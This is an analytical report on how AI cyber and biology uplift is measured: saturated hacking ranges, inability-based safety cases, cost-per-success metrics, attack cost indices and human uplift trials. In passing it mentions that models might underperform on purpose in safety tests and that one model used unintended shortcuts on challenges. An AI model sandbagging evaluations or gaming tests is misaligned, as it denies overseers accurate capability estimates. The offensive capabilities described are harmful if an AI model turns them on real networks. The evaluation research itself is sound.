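A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so a more capable model can't score noticeably higher. AISI's set of puzzles was saturated by May 2026. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the puzzles couldn't show whether these models could also complete tasks that would take an expert 20 or 200 hours.

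AISI kept the budget cap in its study of task lengths partly because, without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The published trend therefore shows what models can do on a small budget, and their actual limit is higher.

The ranges did not stay difficult for much longer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, when AISI first tested GPT-5.5. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. In the summer, two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, came close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

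AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak path for the model to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026). The times and costs below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), and the numbers of runs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

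| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

As well as trying known tools, the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments and wrote their own software. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

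Zero Energy may therefore be saturated already, at least for the newest models. Both Astra models have a perfect score, so their success rates can't show which is better at hacking. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a little over a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money the other needed. Once two models can both complete the hardest task available, a test designed to find the ceiling mainly measures how much time and money they need.

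### Adding defenders

The Last Ones has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. When Mythos Preview solved it, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Zero Energy partly answers that question. It has automated protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system to respond when something looks wrong. AISI turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network is also small and has no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations today. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

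These limitations are serious for judging whether Astra could break into a particular bank, but they matter less for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so the range was hard enough to show a large improvement from one generation to the next.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks, with and without an AI defender. On a business network, it won even against the defender. On a military and infrastructure network, it eventually took over the undefended version but captured none of the 15 machines when the defender was active. The researchers ran too few sessions to estimate how often a defender would win, but a ceiling measured on an undefended network may be well above what the same model could do against an active defender.

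RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders, because capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation. Evaluators still use narrower tests, however. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes used the ExploitBench benchmark in their assessment of the model Kimi K3. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

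### What a failed test can prove

Developers have often used a model's failure on these tests as evidence that it is safe to release. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes this reasoning explicit in what it calls an inability argument.

The developer first describes a specific danger, such as someone with a technical background but no security training using the model to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, that require similar skills and are safe to test. To set a pass mark, it estimates how well cybersecurity apprentices, who are one skill level higher, do on the same tasks. If the model can't bring the untrained person up to the apprentices' level, the developer concludes that the model doesn't create this danger. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the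 easiest dangerous attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Each step can fail. The puzzles may not reflect real attacks, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose puzzles the model is bad at. Poor instructions or tools may have kept the model from doing its best. A model might also underperform on purpose, though Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models. The work by AISI and Irregular adds a more ordinary possibility, that the model failed only because the test ended too soon.

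Even a sound inability argument does little to show whether a model could make known attacks cheaper. In the template, a model provides uplift when it moves someone to a higher skill level, so an apprentice who only works faster with it would show none. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a broader account of uplift that would include "larger-scale or more frequent attacks".

Failure is evidence about cost only when a model can't do even the simplest parts of an attack, because then it probably can't save an attacker much work on them either. This reassurance disappears long before a model reaches expert level. If a model solves every apprentice task and no expert task, a developer could reasonably argue that it won't let anyone carry out expert attacks, but it could still take over much of the routine work in ordinary ones. Its success on the easy tasks therefore matters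 more for assessing cost-lowering uplift than its failure on the hard ones.

The inability argument in cyber largely no longer holds for the most capable models. A developer can't claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to attack a network when it broke into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. The developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent people from using the ability. AISI ran the Astra models with those safeguards switched off, so the results don't show how well the safeguards work.

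### Rare successes and partial help

Evaluators often want to know what a model can do reliably, but reliability may matter less to an attacker than to an employer. AISI's 80% standard for task length would exclude a task that a model completes one time in five, even though an attacker might accept those odds.

Suppose a model completes an attack in only 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

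1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is about 64% for 50 attempts and 87% for 100. An evaluator who ran the test ten times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no success at all, and might report that the attack was beyond the model. Whether an attacker could exploit such a low success rate depends on the price of each attempt, which is why Irregular proposes measuring the expected cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed). It also depends on the victim. Repeated failures do no harm to the attacker in a simulation, but in a real network they may alert the defenders, and then later attempts are no longer independent of earlier ones.

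Most of these tests also have the model work alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, and it noted that a person steering them might improve the results. RAND saw a similar effect without a person when one model saved time and money by building on progress a different model had already made. Two models that each fail a test alone might therefore succeed together.

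The score also doesn't show what kind of help a stuck model would need. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says you can't tell from such a result whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. The attacker would need an expert to get past that step if the model lacked the skill, but someone with much less training might be able to get it moving again if it had only failed to follow the plan.

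## Tests of how much cheaper a model makes an attack

Cost-lowering uplift is how much a model reduces the cost of an attack that criminals already carry out, counting the criminals' labour as well as tools and servers. Evaluators can measure it with the same puzzles and simulated networks as in a test of the hardest attack, but they also need to know what the model's attempts cost and what the same work would have cost without it.

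Google DeepMind researchers published a detailed plan for such a test in 2025. Irregular has since proposed a much simpler measure, which needs only the first of the two figures.

### An inflation index for attacks

Statistics offices measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods again and again. Rodriguez and colleagues propose doing the same with a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose costs evaluators would track as AI improves. They give no formula, but an ordinary price index would look like this:

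*I* = Σ *wᵢ* × (*cᵢ*′ / *cᵢ*)

Here *cᵢ* is the cost of attack *i* without AI, *cᵢ*′ is its cost with AI, and *wᵢ* is the attack's share of the basket. Suppose phishing makes up 80% of a basket and zero-day attacks the other 20% (invented figures). If AI halves the cost of phishing and doesn't change the cost of zero-day attacks, the index falls from 1 to 0.6. If it halves the cost of zero-day attacks instead, the index falls only to 0.9.

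The researchers chose seven types of attack for the basket after reviewing records of past incidents and more than 12,000 cases in which someone had tried to use AI in a cyberattack. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected these cases, which came from over 20 countries. Many were mundane, such as looking up published flaws, getting help with a script or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive.

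| Attack type | What the attacker does | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving up access | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Installs harmful software | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Overloads a service until it stops working | Dyn, 2016 |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts traffic between two parties | Superfish, 2015 |
| SQL injection | Slips commands to a website's database | Heartland Payment Systems, 2008 |
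| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers | Roundcube Webmail, 2024 |

The basket consists of attacks chosen because they were common, could do serious damage, and seemed likely to become easier with AI. The last criterion makes it different from a consumer price index, whose goods aren't chosen because their prices are expected to fall. Costs in the basket will therefore probably fall further than the cost of cyberattacks in general. The basket can still warn defenders where to look first, but it would exaggerate AI's overall effect on the cost of committing cybercrime.

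### Which stages cost the most

Making a step of an attack cheaper matters only if that step was expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore divide each attack into the seven stages of a standard attack chain, from gathering information about the target to achieving the final goal, and then look for the bottlenecks.

For part of this analysis, the researchers picked thirteen major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat them. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated the days of work and the direct expenses for a Google colleague of average skill working without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

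| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (gathering information) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization (building the malicious tool) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation (securing a foothold) | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
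| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or destroying something) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The last row depends heavily on a single case. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the final stage drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

Shares like these limit how much AI can save by helping with one stage. If a stage takes a share *s* of the total cost and AI makes it *k* times cheaper, the whole attack costs

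1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

of what it did before. Even if AI made weaponization free, an attack with these average shares would still cost about 64% as much. In early 2025, Google's cyber threshold required a tenfold fall in cost. On these averages, AI would have to remove practically the entire cost of the five most expensive stages to achieve that. No real attack matches the averages exactly, but a model that is brilliant at one stage and useless at the rest clearly won't make attacks ten times cheaper.

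### A score that nobody calculated

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed testing a model at the bottlenecks and recording how much effort it saved. They suggest comparing its speed with a person's, and measuring how reliably it works, how much skill its user still needs and whether it can repeat a task against many targets. Evaluators would then combine the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score would mean that the model could do more to change the economics of attack.

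An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), with up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or kept trying small variations of the same idea.

Its success rate also varied a lot by skill, from 40% for operational security (staying hidden) and 30% for developing malware to 11% for gathering information and about 6% for exploiting flaws. The researchers say that operational security matters mostly during installation and command and control, the two stages with the smallest shares of the cost in their survey. The model was therefore best at the work where attackers had the least to save.

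A cost score might have shown this, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't calculate one. They publish solve rates and a heat map that shades the stages of each attack by how much AI might reduce their cost. Their survey priced the stages of thirteen historical attacks, but the model worked on 50 puzzles. A cost score would require knowing how much of a stage's cost a solved puzzle represents, which nobody established. The researchers also don't report what the model's attempts cost or how long a person would have needed for the same puzzles.

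Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, judged from these tests that models on their own were unlikely to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". The score of one hard challenge solved out of twelve supports that. They also concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. That conclusion needs different evidence, such as the 12,000 recorded cases, because solve rates don't measure time taken or number of targets.

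### What newer models score

The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash is now out of date. On the same 12 hard challenges, Google's Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those two without them.

Google still treated the challenges as a way to estimate how much cheaper a model makes high-impact attacks. It had studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, and asked one or two experts per attack what each stage had cost. It also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. Multiplying each stage's cost by the share AI could automate would give a rough figure for the saving, which the earlier study lacked. However, Google published none of these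 estimates. Its experts concluded from the test results that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early alert level but had not reached the cyber threshold.

One reason was that Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of the 13 challenges in a second, harder set. Each challenge simulates a complete attack with several stages. Testing complete attacks was sensible because help with a single stage saves an attacker little.

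Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. This rule is reasonable for finding out what a model can do at all, but it doesn't measure how much each success costs. A challenge the model solves every time counts the same as one it solves once in 200 attempts, although each success on the second costs about 200 times as much if the attempts are equally expensive.

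The models of late 2026 score much higher on other tests. Google DeepMind lists scores of 90.5% for Gemini 4 Neon and 88.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol on the SEC-bench Pro benchmark. On ExploitGym, it lists 54.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These benchmarks differ from the 50 challenges of 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's tables also don't include the cost of running the models on these tests.

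### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes the case for expected cost per success, which evaluators can work out from results they already have. With an average cost of *c* per run and a success rate of *p*, it is

*E* = *c* / *p*

Irregular gives two example challenges from its tests of a leading model. In the first, the model had to exploit incorrectly used cryptography. In the second, it had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

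| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Runs per success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | About 59 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | About 24 | $965 |

The model fails both challenges more than 95% of the time, but a success on either costs little enough for a petty criminal to afford. Irregular says evaluators should treat both as "practically solved". Ranking the two by success rate is also misleading, because the model succeeds more than twice as often on the network challenge, but each success there costs over four times as much.

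*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same case for attacks in general. Attackers who can try on a massive scale can profit even if few attempts succeed, and they profit more as models become cheaper to run.

The measure is an average, so a particular attacker may need more money or less. If the runs are independent, someone who pays for 59 runs of the cryptography challenge has about a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes around 175 runs, or about $670, which is three times the expected cost but still not much money.

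### What the cost figure depends on

Failed runs account for nearly all of the cost. A successful run of Irregular's network challenge costs only $7.15 on average, because the model stops once it reaches the goal. The other $958 or so pays for the 23 failed runs that accompany each success. A failed run can continue until it hits the evaluator's limit, which was 1,000 steps in this challenge and 100 in the cryptography one.

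The limit on each run can also distort a cost test, but in the opposite direction from a test of the hardest attack. A generous limit can make success look more expensive than it needs to be, because the evaluator keeps paying for runs that are making no progress. Irregular prefers to set the cutoff by what a realistic attacker could afford.

The figure is also imprecise when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator sees one success in 24 runs at $40 each, which gives an expected cost of $960 per success. A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, so the true expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000. To narrow that range, the evaluator has to pay for many more runs.

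The formula divides by zero when there are no successes. Irregular regards a lack of successes as a likely sign of a real limit on what the model can do, but only if the evaluator reports how much they spent trying. It contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, so the expected cost per success is above about a third of the money spent. Spending $10,000 without a success therefore shows that a success probably costs more than about $3,300, while spending $2 shows only that it probably costs more than about 67 cents.

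At the other extreme, a model that always succeeds has an expected cost equal to its average cost per run. GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this on the AI Security Institute's hardest range, where every completed run succeeded, at a median cost of $168.

Irregular points out that most developers report success rates with little or no information about cost, and names the reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as exceptions. Some people in the security industry want cost reporting to become standard. Slater, who heads a firm that sells continuous AI testing of companies' defences, says in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that public cyber benchmarks are "totally saturated" and that the next ones should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. He has a commercial interest, but the saturated ranges and puzzles support his view.

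### Two designs compared

Cost tests and tests of the hardest attack can use the same tasks and still lead to different conclusions. The table has a separate column for each of the two published forms of the cost test.

| | Test of the hardest attack | Cost test: Rodriguez and colleagues | Cost test: Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the hardest attack the model can carry out? | How much does the model reduce the cost of typical attacks, stage by stage? | How much would an attacker spend on the model for each success? |
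| Measure | Hardest task solved | Cost differential score (proposed); solve rates (published) | Total cost of runs divided by successes |
| Baseline | The experience or time a human expert would need | Experts' estimates of each stage's cost without AI | None |
| Typical error | Taking an early end to the test for a limit of the model | Taking a solved puzzle for a cheaper stage | Taking the model's fees for the price of an attack |

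The missing baseline in the last column matters because the savings depend on it. For the cryptography challenge, $224 is the cost of success with AI. The model would save an attacker nothing if a freelance hacker charged $100 for the same job, but it would cut the cost by about 99% if the hacker charged $20,000. Irregular publishes no human price for either challenge, so its figures show that an attacker could afford the model but not whether using it would save money.

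Rodriguez and colleagues do include costs for human work, but these are estimates by well-paid experts about colleagues at the same company. Using one standard worker makes the thirteen attacks comparable, and a second expert checked or commented on every assessment. But the standard worker earns $500,000 a year, and few criminals earn that much. If a group's members earned a tenth of that, the labour in each stage would cost a tenth as much, and AI could save the group far less money. The estimated shares would change less, as long as labour makes up most of the cost at every stage.

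### The rest of the bill

Model fees are only one of an attacker's expenses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports what AI agents cost on both offensive and defensive security tasks. Its figures cover the model and, for the defensive tasks, paid data services, but exclude the servers the tests ran on, storage and the time analysts would spend reviewing the results. Data fees can also matter. One purchase of a web domain's ownership history cost $1.29, so three would cost about as much as one of Irregular's cryptography runs.

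A ransomware gang would have costs besides the technical work, such as renting servers, negotiating with victims and turning the ransom into money it can spend. The invented group from earlier paid $10,000 per attempt. If a model did $3,000 worth of the technical work for $30, an attempt would still cost $7,030. An evaluator who looked only at that work would report a hundredfold drop in cost, but the gang could make about 40% more attempts for the same money.

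The fees vary by attacker. Irregular notes that a sophisticated group might build better tools than the evaluators have and pay less per success. Someone who can't reproduce the evaluators' setup would pay more.

Model prices also change after the test. Irregular gives the example of a challenge that costs $500 today but might cost $50 in a year. An old cost figure is therefore likely to be too reassuring, even if it was accurate when published. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly or reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can apply current prices. But token counts apply only to the model tested. If an attacker switches to a cheaper model that needs more tokens, only a new test will show whether the switch saves money.

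### Attempts that have consequences

Irregular's formula assumes that the fee is the only loss from a failed attempt. This can be close to true for criminals who attack many poorly watched targets and don't care which one they break into. Irregular recommends the measure mainly for this situation and considers it much less suitable for a state-backed group that wants to get into one particular system, where a single failure might alert the defenders or permanently close the way in.

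At a success rate of 1.7% per attempt, an attacker needs about 59 attempts on average to succeed once. If the target notices and shuts the attacker out after five attempts, the chance of getting in is only about 8%, regardless of the cost per attempt or the attacker's budget.

*StealthBench* (2026) is one attempt to include this risk in the cost of an attack. It tested eight models on hacking challenges, in 771 runs, and used a panel of three AI judges to assess how stealthily each model worked. A run counts as a "safe success", meaning safe for the attacker, if the model found the flag and the panel passed it on stealth.

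| Model | Cost per safe success |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.05 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of safe successes, but each one cost half as much with GLM 5.2. An evaluator who compared only the rates would have picked the wrong model as the best value for an attacker.

This still leaves out most of what an attacker loses by being detected. In effect, *StealthBench* treats a noisy success as a failed run, so the attacker loses the fee. A real attacker might also lose access to the network, a valuable unpublished flaw or their liberty. Another limitation is that the judges are language models reading a record of the run, not security staff watching a network.

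More realistic targets solve part of the problem. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models attack real systems with real defences and can look for their own way in. Irregular starts every run from the same configuration to keep the results comparable, which is good practice for a benchmark. But this means the defences don't change in response to earlier attempts, whereas a company that has just fought off an intruder may change its passwords and install updates before the next one arrives.

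### A basket of past attacks

Evaluators can apply Irregular's measure to any task they can build, but an index has to start from a list of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues draw their list from what people have already done, and their 12,000 cases cover only incidents that somebody noticed. The sources include the activity of known state-backed groups on Gemini models, which Google can observe, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record.

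An index with a fixed basket would hide part of a fall in attack costs if attackers switched to the methods that became cheaper. Consumer price indexes have a related problem. When beef becomes expensive, people buy more chicken, so a fixed basket exaggerates the rise in their cost of living. In the invented basket with 80% phishing and 20% zero-day attacks, suppose AI made zero-day attacks ten times cheaper and left the cost of phishing unchanged. The index would fall by only 18%, from 1 to 0.82. But criminals might then replace much of their phishing with zero-day attacks, and those who switched would gain far more than 18%.

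Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating the basket and want it to cover attacks that experts anticipate as well as those already in use. Updating the weights would account for attackers who switch between known methods, but not for attacks that were impossible before AI, because the index compares each attack's cost with its earlier cost and those attacks had no earlier cost.

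## Trials that compare people with and without AI

When evaluators test a model by itself, they can only estimate what a person would have managed without it. A randomised uplift trial measures this directly. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to two groups and give both groups the same tasks, but let only one group use AI. If the difference in the groups' results is too large to be luck, AI probably caused it.

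The baseline group works without AI but can usually still use the ordinary internet, so the trial measures what AI adds to a search engine. Researchers score how many people finish the task, how far the others get and how long the work takes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems with such trials. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of tasks, which would make trials easier to compare.

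### Time saved and tasks finished

One trial can measure both kinds of uplift. AI provides cost-lowering uplift if it saves time for people who would have finished anyway, and ceiling-raising uplift for novices if it increases the share of them who finish.

The difficulty is that nobody knows which people in the AI group would have finished without it. Suppose each group has 100 people (all numbers invented). Without AI, 40 finish, in 5 hours on average. With AI, 40 equally able people finish in 4 hours, and another 20, who would otherwise have failed, finish in 7. The average for the AI group's 60 finishers is

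(40 × 4 + 20 × 7) / 60 = 5 hours

AI saved the more able people a fifth of their time. A researcher who compared only the finishers would see no time saved, because the finishers with AI also include slower people who would not have finished without it.

A time limit can cause the opposite mistake, making cost-lowering uplift look like ceiling-raising uplift. Someone who needs ten hours to finish a task alone and seven with AI will pass an eight-hour trial only with AI. A patient attacker could finish the task without AI, so using it would only save them three hours.

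### RAND's hacking trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a RAND trial of hacking tasks that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants, some novices and some with more technical skill, worked on challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The half with AI used chatbots from the leading developers, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

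The trial included three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. RAND found that novices gained more from AI than technical participants did, both on the easiest chain and in speed.

| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest attack chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

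The first row measures ceiling-raising uplift and the second measures cost-lowering uplift. If an attacker's costs were proportional to the time spent, working 2.2 times faster would cut them by about 55%.

Neither the speed differences nor most of the differences in completed attacks are statistically significant. With 157 people in two equal groups, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can be as much as 16 percentage points either way, and it is wider for novices alone. An 18-point rise would matter a great deal if it were real, but these results are weak evidence either way on whether AI helped.

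Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in each chain and less later in the attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

RAND advises researchers to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly produce more successful attacks. Suppose, for example, that half of novices get through the early steps of an attack and 2% of those get through the last one, so 1% finish. If AI raises the success rate on the early steps to 90%, 1.8% finish, but if it instead raises the rate on the last step to 10%, 5% finish.

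Researchers can also learn the most from a limited number of people by testing the bottleneck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 5%, they would need roughly 280 people in each group. If they tested only the last step, where the rise is from 2% to 10%, they would need about 130 in each group.

The models' safeguards also slowed down the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. An attacker using a model without safeguards would have avoided this delay.

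### Hacking trials before and after

Meta had run a smaller trial two years earlier, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped 62 of the company's employees to hack. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on one challenge without the model, then an hour on a similar challenge with it.

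With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert completed every phase, even with the model.

Everyone worked without the model first, so some of the non-experts' improvement may have come from practice. That would exaggerate both the time saved and the progress made. On the other hand, some people were short of time in the second hour because they had meetings.

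The newest trial found much larger effects. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair who could use AI. That person got Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, powered by a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network.

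| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid security findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Broke into the outer part of the network | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Obtained findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

All 40 people could break into the outer network, so AI did not raise the ceiling there. But it did lower the cost of each valid finding by about 60%, counting pay and fees. The AI group produced 173% more valid findings, and the model's fees came to about 5% of what the researchers paid the participants. This estimate leaves out the time experts spent checking the reports, including the quarter of the AI group's submissions that they rejected.

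The internal machines are better evidence of ceiling-raising uplift, because most people without AI never reached them. Some of those 17 people might have reached them with another week, so part of the gap could still be a difference in speed.

AI did not raise the ceiling for the group as a whole, since the best score came from someone working without it. Two people without AI also got into the internal network by a route that nobody with AI managed to use. Of the 13 successful AI users, 12 came in through the same application, so securing it might have stopped most of them.

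When Yu and colleagues ran the same AI without a person, it produced 22 valid findings but never reached an internal machine. It kept working on an application that led nowhere. One participant's AI started on the same application but got further into the network after the participant told it to switch to another.

This trial used a newer model than RAND's trial did, and an agent instead of a chatbot, which may explain why its effects were much larger. The participants and targets also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

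A hacking contest had many more participants but offers a weaker comparison, because its teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the 72-hour contest, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, but they may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with.

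### Biology trials ask what novices can do

Biology trials mostly test whether a novice can reach a capability that trained people already have, which matches the wording about novices in several safety frameworks. Few try to measure how much money or time AI would save a trained group.

OpenAI's January 2024 study was an early exception, since it included both 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Graders scored their written answers to questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

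Later written tests found larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a test in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory procedure.

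A small planning trial for Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Kimi K3, a model already available, as its baseline instead of the internet. One group of novices used Kimi K3 and the other used Beam, the company's new model. The trial was meant to inform a judgement about Beam's marginal risk, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone.

A good written plan doesn't prove that its author could carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. In its pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a practical task, some with AI and some with only the internet. The AI group tended to do better, but ten people are far too few to establish whether AI helped.

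*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. It gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks chosen as proxies for the skills needed to make a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters turned off.

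In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. These results surprised many forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 respondents, including biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. The forecast was that 27% of participants would complete the tasks with AI and 12% without it.

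AI may still have helped with parts of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, although participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

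On one task, growing cells, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as still working when the trial ended. More people succeeded with AI (69%, against 55%), so some of the six-day difference probably comes from additional successes rather than from faster ones, which would be evidence of cost-lowering uplift.

Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may have struggled because some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Bad advice was another cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat logs and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis found that 56 people had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the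 practical step may therefore have been as high as 41% rather than 21%. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, so a new trial might find more uplift.

### Which way the errors point

Some weaknesses make a trial underestimate uplift, and others make it overestimate one kind but not the other.

| Weakness | Estimate of cost-lowering uplift | Estimate of ceiling-raising uplift |
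|---|---|---|
| Few participants or few successes | Imprecise, or impossible if nobody finishes | Imprecise |
| Models older than those attackers now use | Probably too low | Probably too low |
| Refusals that a real attacker could avoid | Too low | Too low |
| Speed compared only among finishers | Too low if AI helps slower people finish | Not affected |
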